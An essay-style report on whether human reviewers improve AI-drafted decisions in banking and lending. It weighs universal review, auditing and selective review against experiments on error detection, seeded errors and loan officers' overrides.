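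Some of the guidance in Green's survey treats a decision as automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often, so a reviewer has to disagree regularly to show that she is doing her job. Suppose a model drafts 100 approvals and refusals and gets 97 right. If the reviewer overrides ten of them, she changes at least seven right decisions to wrong ones. Green advises institutions that expect to need many overrides to improve the algorithm or stop using it.

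Green's second main criticism is that human review makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts the blame for their errors to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy it. An underwriter who misses an error in a credit memo could be in a similar position to those investigators, since her managers picked the model and set her workload.

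Others have since made similar complaints. *Humanwashing* (2026) says that AI developers offer "a human in the loop" as reassurance without looking closely enough at what the human's oversight consists of. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

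Green would require institutions to justify an algorithm before anyone uses it. A public agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Green would rule out some uses however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by its results in rigorous tests and the stakes of the decision. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions mostly or entirely alone if they need little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no role in decisions that need a lot. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the algorithm would have a role only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

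If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must also show that they can. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and continuing to monitor oversight after the launch. The agency then publishes its justification and waits for the public or an elected body to approve it. He bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. For a private lender, the nearest equivalents to the council would be the bank's board and its banking supervisor, who could hold back a lending model until the bank had tested whether its own underwriters catch deliberately planted errors.

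The weakest point in Green's argument is the premise that better design can't fix review. He concedes that this is an open empirical question, and sees promise in ideas such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. But he doubts that training or design can overcome the structural mismatch and the contradictory aims. He adds that even perfect reviewers would not help against a system that is unjust when it works as intended. If a bank uses a model to charge higher rates to customers who are unlikely to shop around, reviewers could correct every miscalculated rate, and their diligence would make the practice harder to criticise.

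### Where the machine is more accurate, let it decide and audit it

If reviewers tend to make an accurate model's decisions worse, a firm could take them out of the process and check the model's results in bulk. In support of this argument, *Rise of the Machines* (2024), a randomised experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting outperformed human underwriting.

Huq makes the argument in legal terms. He concludes that no general right to a human decision follows from concerns about accuracy, from people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, from a claim to individual treatment, or from wider effects on society. Instead he tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at a minimum one from a system that doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards of performance. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a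 Better Decision* (2024) sums up his position as a demand for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Under such a regime, an auditor would examine thousands of decisions together, so she could compare predicted defaults with actual ones, as with any credit score, and check whether errors fell more heavily on one group of applicants. An underwriter who sees one file at a time can't do either. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* explains why individual appeals are a poor substitute. If mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low grades, and the grades were right, human reviewers may wrongly raise some of them, adding to the total number of errors. The same could happen at a bank if mostly well-advised borrowers ask for a second look.

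Huq also thinks dignity sometimes favours the machine. He cites an automated therapist whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants might feel the same about an automated interface. A borrower who has fallen behind on payments might too.

Green and Huq reach similar conclusions from different facts. Green relies heavily on research showing that people defer too much to machines. Huq, writing a year earlier, saw no strong evidence that people do this with machine learning. His argument depends more on the machine's accuracy. He would not let a machine decide where historical data is lacking or misleading, where there is no clear outcome to predict, or where the decision has an ethical component.

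Supporters of auditing assume that audits can find errors, which is doubtful in lending, where wrong rejections usually stay hidden. Huq's limits partly answer this objection, because they exclude machine decisions where the available data would mislead. A lender could also get some of the missing data by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, though it would lose money on some of them.

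### Review some decisions, and design the task

Supporters of selective review observe that a person's contribution varies from case to case. They also rely heavily on the experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which discretion improved credit risk only for private firms that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For all other firms, private or public, lenders who relied mainly on the model did just as well. If this pattern is general, an underwriter's time is better spent on a family workshop with no public records than on a listed manufacturer.

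Reviewers' attention is also limited. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three arrangements, in which a person approves each decision, monitors a stream of decisions and steps in when something looks wrong, or sets the system's objectives and reviews its aggregate results. Approving each decision gives the most control but turns into rubber-stamping when volumes are high. People monitoring a stream of decisions become less vigilant over time. Aggregate review works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. A bank might let software adjust credit card limits, have an analyst watch the daily pattern of adjustments, and send every mortgage refusal to an underwriter.

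Some supervisors accept a version of this. In a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026) asks for oversight proportionate to the risk, with more formal and robust processes where people's rights are at stake and lighter ones elsewhere. Cao similarly advises banks to settle the limits of delegation in advance.

Selective review also depends on the task that the remaining reviewers get. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an overlooked but critical part of oversight. For an underwriter, this could cover how many files she receives, what she sees first and how easily she can reach the source documents. Two recent papers show how a firm might use data to decide which files to send her:

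- Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how often people classified a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate of whether it was true. The machine should decide where its own estimate is more reliable than the people who have seen it, and people should decide the rest.
- *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) starts from experts' evaluations of an AI system's answers. The firm uses them to set a rule for releasing some answers and passing others to experts, so that the error rate among the released answers stays under a chosen limit. The paper also proves a lower bound on the human effort this takes, so the experts' work never drops to zero.

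The most questionable premise here is that a firm can tell which cases need a person. Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), a summary of common myths identified by the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists the belief that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations. Most systems can't accurately detect their own limits. A model that wasn't trained on incomes like the newly arrived engineer's may reject his application with high confidence, and his file would then never reach an underwriter.

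*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) adds a mathematical difficulty. It concerns yes-or-no decisions for which each party, human or machine, states a probability. These probabilities are calibrated, which means that things a party rates at 90% happen 90% of the time. The firm wants a fixed rule that turns the stated probabilities into a decision and never does worse than the least accurate party. The theorem shows that a rule can guarantee this in every possible setting only if it essentially always follows the same party. (There is an exception for cases where another party is completely certain.)

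A sensible rule, such as following whichever of the underwriter and the model is more confident, can do worse than either alone. Suppose the two assess 35 applicants, giving each either a 90% or a 40% chance of repaying. Both say 90% for 27 applicants and 40% for two others, and all 29 repay. They disagree about the remaining six, all of whom default. The underwriter gives three of these 90%, and the model gives the other three 90%. Both are calibrated, since 27 of the 30 applicants each rated at 90% repaid, as did two of the five each rated at 40%. Either alone would get 30 cases right. But a lender that follows the more confident party would approve all six defaulters and get only 27 right.

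Supporters of selective review can answer that a firm doesn't need a rule that works everywhere. With records of similar cases, the lender would see that it should approve only when both parties say 90%, which gets 33 of the 35 right. That rule might fail at another bank, so each firm has to collect its own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues did so for their fact-checking task, then tested five designs in a second experiment. Their accuracy predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

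But better models may reduce the role of selective review. Agarwal and colleagues ran their first experiments with GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When they recalculated the best design for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the design still involved sending some cases to people but was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The fact-checkers had nobody to ask, whereas a loan officer can interview the applicant, so the result may not hold for lending.

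### What each view needs to be true

Some of this disagreement is about values. Someone who believes that only a human may refuse a family a mortgage, however accurate the machine is, has no reason to change their mind because of an error rate. But most of the premises are factual, and they may be true for some kinds of decision and false for others. Reviewers might catch a wrong amount in a ledger entry but miss a bad argument in a credit memo, and a bank could then reasonably adopt a different view for each.

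| Question | Universal review needs | Institutional oversight or audit needs | Selective review needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers notice errors in AI drafts? | Yes, even with a full caseload | No, and training or redesign helps little | Yes, if they get fewer cases and a well-designed task |
| Do their changes improve decisions? | Yes, on average | No, they do at least as much harm as good | Yes, for kinds of case that the firm can identify |
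| Can a firm tell in advance which cases need a person? | No, or it could safely automate the others | No, but tests and audits can find a system's faults across many cases | Yes, from its own data |
| Do reviewers protect applicants from unfair treatment? | Yes, by catching unfair refusals one at a time | No, they miss the pattern or add biases of their own | Yes, in the cases that reach them, while other checks cover the rest |
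| Do reviewers keep their expertise? | Yes, reviewing drafts is enough practice | No, so review gets weaker over time | Yes, even if they see mostly hard cases |
| Can reviewers fairly answer for the result? | Yes, they have the time and authority to change it | No, managers and vendors make the choices that matter | Yes for the cases they decide, while the firm answers for the others |

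## Do reviewers notice errors in AI drafts?

### Why attention falls as drafts improve

Checking a draft takes time whether or not the draft is wrong. Suppose that a draft is wrong with probability *p*, that a check finds the error with probability *d*, that a missed error costs *L*, and that the check itself costs *c*. Checking pays only when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

A hypothetical clerk approves AI-drafted payments to suppliers. Each check costs $5 of her time and has a 60% chance of catching an error if there is one, and a missed error costs her company $400. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, a check saves the company $12 on average, more than the $5 it costs. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, the saving falls to $2.40, and the company would be better off if she approved the payments unread. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 2.1%.

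The clerk may weigh these costs differently from her company. If she would get only a mild reprimand for missing an error, and would pay $40 to avoid it, checking is worthwhile for her only when more than a fifth of the drafts are wrong. Pressure to work fast makes this agency problem worse. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services, said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that people with an incentive to speed through a process would probably "defer to the AI and say it looks good."

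The clerk also has to guess *p*. Her main evidence is the errors she has noticed, and she doesn't notice them all. If 5% of drafts are wrong and she finds 60% of the errors, she sees an error in only 3% of drafts. If she then checks less because the drafts seem good, she will find fewer errors, and the drafts will seem even better.

A short run of error-free drafts is weak evidence that reviewers can stop checking. In Lijo's worked example, checking is no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and a firm would have to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Too much suspicion also does less harm than too much trust. In the same example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times as common as they are wastes about 7 minutes per draft, roughly a fifth of the loss from the opposite mistake.

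So far *d* has stayed constant, but people get worse at finding things that are rarer. Psychologists have studied this mostly through visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Between those two conditions, *p* falls by a factor of 50 but *p* × *d* falls by a factor of 66, so the case for checking weakens faster than the error rate falls. Training doesn't remove the problem, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites studies that found miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners.

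One cause of missed targets in X-ray searches could easily apply to reading credit memos too, although the two tasks are not much alike. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who rarely see a target can get into the habit of responding "nothing there" before they have finished looking. An underwriter who has clicked "approve" on her last 60 drafts might approve the next one before she has finished reading it.

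*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the operators who monitor automated industrial plants, cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Underwriters whose bank makes them tick a box beside each figure may also do so without noticing the figure. But they have one advantage over plant operators, because each draft is a new case that they have to act on.

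Green also takes from Bainbridge the argument that people are badly placed to check a system that decides better than they do. Bainbridge adds that a computer can weigh more factors, more precisely, than a person can follow in real time, so the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She says that if a firm wants people to check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even where another method would work better.

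She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously, which language models often don't. Leigh Coney, a consultant whom American Banker quotes, says that experts are used to judging work quickly by its pattern, so a draft that looks professional may not prompt them to think harder. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told the paper that AI output had become so good that he could see people failing to verify it as they should.

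Other bankers share his concern. Wolters Kluwer (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, followed by misaligned incentives (27%), a lack of skills (21%) and staff's use of unauthorised AI tools (17%). The poll doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors. The top two answers are also hard to tell apart in practice, because an underwriter who approves a draft unread to meet a quota leaves the same record as one who approves it because they trust the AI too much.

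### Counting the errors that remain after review

Imagine a bank that produces 10,000 AI drafts, of which 300 are wrong. Its reviewers catch 44% of the wrong ones, or 132, and correct them properly. That leaves 168. But they also wrongly change 1% of the 9,700 right drafts, which adds 97 new errors. The total falls only from 300 to 265, although the reviewers have checked every draft and corrected 132 mistakes. (These figures are illustrative. The 44% is close to what one experiment with managers found, but the 1% is an assumption.)

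If the reviewers wrongly changed 1.4% of the correct drafts instead of 1%, the benefit would disappear and the bank would end up with slightly more errors than it started with.

The same reviewers would introduce more errors than they fix if the drafts became accurate enough. Suppose a new model produces only 100 wrong drafts in 10,000. The reviewers catch 44 and miss 56, and they wrongly change 99 of the 9,900 correct ones. The bank ends up with 155 errors, compared with 100 without review. With these detection and false-correction rates, review reduces the number of errors only if more than about 2.2% of the drafts are wrong.

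Some errors cost more than others, so review could still be worthwhile if the 44 errors include a $2 million loan to an insolvent builder and most of the false corrections are small changes to an interest rate. A bank that records only how many mistakes its reviewers fixed can't tell whether this is true of its own reviews.

### Managers who reviewed documents with seeded errors

The most relevant experiment for finance is in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from Boston University and the research institute of the consulting firm BCG recruited finance managers to review budget documents and human resources managers to review job descriptions. All of the managers regularly reviewed such documents at work. Each had 20 minutes to review as many as possible of five documents, all of which contained errors the researchers had planted.

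Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the description of who had written them. A third of the managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another third read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to them and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a human employee. The final sample was 813 managers, of whom 713 submitted documents that the researchers could score.

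Managers who thought they were reviewing the output of an AI tool caught 41% of the errors. About 30% of the passages they flagged were not errors. The "AI employee" label had no significant average effect on how many errors managers caught or on requests for further review.

Managers also caught about 41% of the errors when they thought a person had written the documents, so their low detection rate is not evidence of automation bias. It may simply be hard to find mistakes in somebody else's budget in a few minutes. That is still a problem for universal review, which requires reviewers to notice errors even with a full caseload.

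The rate in a real bank could be higher or lower than 41%. Managers there know their own department's figures, could take longer to review a draft, and have more at stake than participants in an experiment. But every document in the experiment contained errors, whereas a real reviewer might read dozens of good drafts between bad ones.

The result that has attracted most attention concerns a minority of managers. In an earlier survey of 1,261 managers, from which the participants came, 23% said that their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. In this group the "AI employee" label did make a difference:

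| Managers whose firms list AI agents on a chart | "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 7 points lower |
| Share of flagged passages that were errors | 70% | 8 points lower |
| F1 score, which combines the two | 0.44 | 0.07 lower |
| Asked for a second reviewer, at a possible cost | 50% | 22 points higher |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 9 points lower |
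| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 8 points higher |

With the "AI employee" label, these managers caught only about 30% of the errors. Wiles and colleagues summarise the change as a 16% fall in error catching, and the rise in requests for further review as 44%. Both are relative changes, and the 16% refers to the F1 score. (The share of errors caught fell by 19% in relative terms.)

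Among managers whose firms had no AI agents on their organization charts, calling the AI an employee had almost no effect on error catching, and the estimate was slightly positive. Any press account that says managers in general catch 16% fewer errors when a company calls its AI an employee is therefore wrong.

There are reasons to be careful even about the narrower claim. If the final sample had the same proportion of such firms as the survey, only about 60 managers in this group saw each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign managers to companies, so something else about these companies may explain the difference. Wiles and colleagues found that firm size, the technology industry and managers' daily use of AI did not produce the same pattern. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't mention the organisation-chart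 comparison, and the detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the team chose the comparison in advance.

The increase in requests for a second reviewer may mean that managers were passing on work they should have done themselves, as Wiles and colleagues worry, or that they were getting help they needed. Nearly everyone asked when the request was free. In the version that counted, managers gained lottery-style tickets if they asked after catching fewer than half of the errors, and lost tickets if they asked after catching more. Most had caught fewer than half, so asking was often the right choice. In firms with AI agents on their organization charts, the "AI employee" label brought managers' requests more into line with their results, by about 17 points. These managers reviewed less well, but they also seem to have been readier to get help when they needed it.

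Managers were generally poor judges of their own reviews. With the "AI tool" label, their decision on whether to ask for help matched their performance only 58% of the time, little better than chance. A bank that lets reviewers decide when to seek a second opinion would be relying on this judgement.

Shifting responsibility to the AI doesn't change who has to answer for a bad budget, since nobody can discipline an AI system. One manager told the researchers that a mistake by the AI was "not on you as a human". If bank managers think this way, they have less reason to look for mistakes.

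### Copying errors and conceptual errors

A detection rate of 41% is an average over different kinds of errors, and a larger experiment shows how much the kind matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The participants were online workers in the United States, not finance staff, but the task resembles checking a figure in a credit memo against a borrower's accounts. Each person saw ten tables, each with a proposed value, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers wrote the proposed values themselves and modelled the mistakes on ones that language models had made with similar tables.

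Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typos, such as two swapped digits. They caught about 77% when the value came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% when they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to spot the error. One table contained a correct value that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it, and the rest would have wrongly corrected it.

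This pattern is a problem for anyone reviewing drafts by current models. To notice the wrong earnings subtotal in Hahn and colleagues' lending task, for example, a reviewer has to know which definition of earnings applies. A credit professional should catch more of these errors than an online worker, but the experiment can't show how many more. It does suggest that reviewers could reliably catch copying errors in ledger entries but not conceptual errors in memos, which would favour selective review over one rule for all drafts.

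Beck and colleagues also varied three features of the task:

- **Having to type a correction.** Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer values and missed more errors. However, they also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. A regression that adjusted for other factors found no difference in accuracy.
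- **Early impressions.** For some participants the first three values were all correct, and for others all three were wrong. This had no measurable effect on how they handled the next seven.
- **A bonus.** Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. They were no more accurate than the rest.

In the first result, the typing requirement made reviewers less likely to reject suggestions, whether right or wrong. The paper's abstract says the requirement reduced engagement and increased acceptance of wrong suggestions, which on its own sounds like a loss of quality. Whether a bank should want fewer rejections depends on how often its drafts are wrong. In the study, four of the seven values that counted were wrong, so missed errors had a large effect on accuracy. In a bank where 3% of drafts are wrong, avoiding false corrections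 could matter more.

Early impressions had no effect, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people don't stop checking after three good drafts. But the task covered ten tables and took perhaps ten minutes, so it can't show how carefully an underwriter would check after six months of good drafts.

People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Some participants had answered a short survey about AI and automation a week before the task. The more sceptical respondents caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey. A bank would still benefit from considering who reviews its AI drafts, since the enthusiasts who volunteer to test a new system may be the least likely to notice its mistakes.

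Wrong values didn't slow people down. They spent an average of 54 seconds on a table with a wrong value and 55 seconds on one with a right value. A manager tracking the time staff spent on each draft could not have told from these times which errors they had seen.

### Evidence from education: seeing an error but not fully correcting it

A reviewer can notice that a draft is wrong and still correct it too little. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's five answers to an exercise, a list marking each answer right or wrong, and a score of 5 out of 10. This score was too harsh for half of the teachers, whose pupil deserved an 8, and too lenient for the other half, whose pupil deserved a 2. The researchers also varied whether the score came from a human colleague or an AI system.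 The teachers then gave their own score.

When a colleague's score was too harsh, the teachers' own scores were still 1.4 points away from the fair one on average, compared with 1.6 points when the harsh score came from the AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label made the gap 22% larger, compared with about 14% before adjustment. The label made no significant difference when the score was too lenient.

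The teachers were equally poor at correcting lenient scores under both labels. They ended up 1.8 to 1.9 points away from the fair score, which is further than in the harsh case. A failure to spot the mistake can hardly explain all of these gaps, since the list of right and wrong answers practically gave the teachers the fair score. The proposed score seems to have pulled their own scores towards it, even when it came from a person.

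The AI label appeared to have a larger effect on younger teachers, those with a postgraduate degree and those who were confident with technology, though some of these differences are too uncertain to rely on. Years of teaching made no significant difference, which doesn't fully match Choi and Xie's finding that less experienced accountants tended to accept uncertain ledger entries.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred to harsh AI scores because they saw the system as competent. This explanation is less convincing than their main result. They asked about competence only after the teachers had given their scores, and the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague whether its scores were harsh or lenient.

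In lending, the nearest equivalent to a harsh score is a recommendation to refuse a borrower who would repay. If underwriters behave like these teachers, they would be more likely to accept such a recommendation from an AI than from a colleague. The mistake would probably stay hidden, as most wrong rejections do. But this is a hypothesis for banks to test, because a teacher marking one exercise in an online survey is in a very different position from an underwriter who has the borrower's file and can make phone calls.

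### Can firms make reviewers more attentive?

The most commonly suggested remedy is to plant errors in live work. Coney recommends that companies do this from time to time, record whether reviewers find the errors, and share the results anonymously with the team. American Banker gives no results from a bank that has tried it. The closest tests, from visual search, had discouraging results.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the problem of people missing rare targets particularly stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs, forcing them to respond more slowly, and mixing in other targets that appeared more often. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked. It interrupted normal searching, which had no feedback, with short bursts in which targets were common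 and people learned at once whether they had been right. In a breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that people detected no more cancers when extra test cases were inserted than when two people screened each image.

A bank that wanted to copy the successful method would give its underwriters a short practice session with many seeded errors and immediate feedback before they returned to their normal files. Scattering a few errors across the month would not replicate the method.

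With the successful method, people also reported more targets that weren't there. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse the problem as a shift in people's criterion, the amount of evidence they require before they report a target. People who require less evidence will find more of the real targets and raise more false alarms.

In the example of 10,000 drafts, suppose that training raised the share of errors caught from 44% to 60% but doubled false corrections from 1% to 2%. The reviewers would miss 120 errors and introduce 194, leaving the bank with 314 errors, more than the 300 it had before review. A bank can limit this damage by requiring a reviewer who suspects an error to check the source document before changing the draft. This works for ledger entries, but there may be no document that settles a doubtful argument in a credit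 memo.

Bainbridge also thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Seeded errors may be less harmful if reviewers know that errors are being seeded and learn afterwards which ones were real, but that too needs testing.

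Seeded errors are easier to defend as a way of measuring detection, because a bank otherwise has no direct way of knowing how many errors its reviewers miss. If reviewers catch about 40%, the bank has to seed roughly 90 errors to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. That is feasible for a team, but an underwriter who reviews 2,000 drafts a year, 2% of them seeded, would see only 40, which is too few to compare her fairly with a colleague. The bank must also remove any seeded errors that reviewers miss before the decisions take effect. If its staff are like the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, they will miss most of them.

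If the bank plants only swapped digits, the test could overstate how well its reviewers catch other errors. They may catch around 80% of the swapped digits, but might catch fewer than a third of the drafts that use the wrong definition of earnings. The planted errors therefore have to resemble the mistakes that the bank's own system makes, so someone has to study those mistakes first.

Better incentives may help, but the evidence is mixed. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no effect, but it was small and rewarded overall accuracy. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, though a target's rarity still mattered more than its reward. A bank could try rewarding underwriters for finding errors, but it would also have to penalise false corrections,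 or underwriters would have a reason to change correct drafts.

Motivation other than money may also help reviewers notice errors. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that reviewers are more likely to stay alert if they feel the AI is helping them with their own work and they still make the decision that counts. Visual-search research offers some support. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people who were more motivated by the task itself missed fewer rare targets. It also found that giving people false feedback helped, but a bank would struggle to keep doing this with its own underwriters.

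Many of the other proposals, including those below, come without any reported test. Coney suggests rotating review among teams, bringing in outside experts, and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes that others have missed. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person responsible for each AI agent and setting minimum standards for review. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people judge drafts and correct them, so that finding an error doesn't mean extra work for whoever finds it.

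The last suggestion is relevant to a common-sense rule that a bank might adopt, requiring underwriters to justify every override in writing. The rule would create a useful record, but, much like the typing requirement, it would also make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing with it. It could reduce false corrections, or it could lead tired underwriters to approve drafts they suspect are wrong. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would react this way, but leave the question for others to test.

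## Do reviewers' changes improve loans and investment advice?

A reviewer who notices a weakness in a draft still has to come up with something better. Suppose an AI draft recommends lending a bakery $50,000 at 12%, and the loan officer, who has talked to the owner, lends $80,000 at 10% instead. The bakery repays on time, but the bank will never know what it would have earned on the draft's terms. The owner might have accepted 12%, or she might have gone to a competitor.

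### The outcome that nobody sees

The value of an override is the profit under the reviewer's decision minus the profit under the draft. The bank only ever observes the first of these. How much the missing half matters depends on what the reviewer changed:

| Draft recommends | Reviewer decides | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Loan | The profit or loss on a loan that the draft would have prevented |
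| Loan | Refusal | Nothing about whether the borrower would have repaid |
| Loan | Loan on other terms | The profit on the reviewer's terms only |

Overridden refusals are the easiest to judge, because the alternative was no loan. The bank can compare its profit with zero, or with what the money would have earned elsewhere. It still has to measure profit rather than the share of borrowers who repaid. Suppose an underwriter overrides 100 refusals and 90 of the borrowers repay. If each good loan earns $1,000 and each default loses $12,000, her overrides have cost the bank $30,000.

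Researchers have three ways around the problem. They can estimate the missing profit, which requires assumptions about how the borrower would have behaved. They can let chance decide which lenders are free to override. Or they can ask people to review old loans whose outcomes are already known, though this only works for loans that somebody once granted. (The car-lending experiment mentioned earlier set machine underwriting against human underwriting, so it can't show what a person adds to a machine's draft.)

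### Two estimates from the same 18,490 loans

Chen and colleagues used the first approach to study the Chinese small-business lender described earlier, whose loan officers interview each applicant after reading the AI's report. They examined 18,490 loans the company approved in 2024. The company assigned applications to its 24 officers at random, so no officer systematically got better applicants. But an officer reviewed every application, so the study has no comparison group of loans made on the AI's terms alone.

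The officers were more generous than the AI. They approved an average credit line of 161,846 yuan, 27% more than the AI recommended, at 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and for about 25 months instead of 17. In 61% of the loans they approved, the AI had recommended refusal. (It proposes an amount, a rate and a term even when it advises against lending.)

Chen and colleagues use the borrower's actual behavior to estimate what the company would have earned on the AI's terms. In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 and repaid it within the year, and the company made 5,933 yuan. They assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much. On 50,000 yuan at the AI's higher rate, the company would have made 3,491 yuan. They therefore credit the officer with a gain of 2,442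 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

However, the 100,000 yuan this borrower drew was within the AI's limit. If he had needed that amount whatever his limit, he could have borrowed all of it on the AI's terms, and the company would have made twice 3,491, or 6,982 yuan. The officer's change would then have cost the company about 1% of the loan. Chen and colleagues consider a fixed need unrealistic, since people tend to borrow more when their limit is higher. When they assumed a fixed need anyway, most of their results became much weaker.

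Another assumption decides whether the officers helped on average. The drafts of December 2025 and April 2026 use the same loans but differ in the interest rate they assign to borrowers whom the AI would have refused:

| | December 2025 draft | April 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rate assumed for borrowers the AI would refuse | The AI's own proposed rate | The average rate on loans approved the month before |
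| Average rate on the AI's terms, all loans | 18.15% | 16.39% |
| Average profit per loan on the AI's terms | 13,377 yuan | 12,109 yuan |
| Average profit per loan on the officers' terms | 13,153 yuan | 13,153 yuan |
| Mean effect of officers' changes, as a share of the amount lent | −0.495% | +0.209% |
| Share of loans in which the changes lowered value | About 48% | About 43% |

The officers' actual results are identical in the two drafts. Their average contribution changed from a loss to a gain because the AI's hypothetical profit fell by about 1,270 yuan per loan.

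There are good reasons for the change. The AI's proposed rates for risky applicants were often so high that the applicants might have declined, and a company that refused them could have lent the money to someone else. But the April method combines other borrowers' interest rate with this borrower's repayment record, so it doesn't describe any loan the company would have made. If the company had followed the AI, it would have refused these applicants. It had brought back its officers because it was refusing too many people, so it may not have had enough acceptable borrowers to lend the money to instead. In that case the fair comparison is with a profit of about zero, and every profitable loan made by overriding a refusal counts as a gain, so the officers could look much better than in either draft.

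Loan officers' changes could also look worse under a different assumption about defaults. In a discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, Miao Liu of Boston College objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. Suppose an officer doubles a loan and the larger repayments ruin the borrower. The method treats him as someone who would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, so it counts only the extra money lost against the officer and leaves out the profit that the smaller loan would have made. The same assumption also gives officers no credit if their lower rates and longer terms kept a struggling business from defaulting.

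The sample contains only loans that officers approved, so it leaves out every applicant whom the AI accepted and an officer turned away. This missing group includes all of the officers' wrong rejections. Liu would worry little if the group were less than 5% of the AI's approvals, but he would want much stronger caveats at 20 or 30%.

Results also varied widely between loans, with a standard deviation of about 6.2 percentage points around the 0.209% average. In the December draft, even after trimming the extremes, the officers' worst changes lost 27% of the amount lent, while their best gained 11%. The larger losses explain how the typical change in that draft could be slightly profitable while the average was a loss.

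### Information, incentives and fatigue

The differences between loans are more reliable than the average because an error in the hypothetical profit matters less if it is similar across the loans being compared. The April draft gives these effects on officers' contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent. Italics mark effects that are not statistically significant.

| Feature of the loan or the officer | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
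|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 | *+0.26* | +0.48 |
| Comment covers the firm's prospects | 14% | +0.22 | *+0.02* | +0.47 |
| Comment mentions family support | 13% | +0.46 | *+0.20* | +0.79 |
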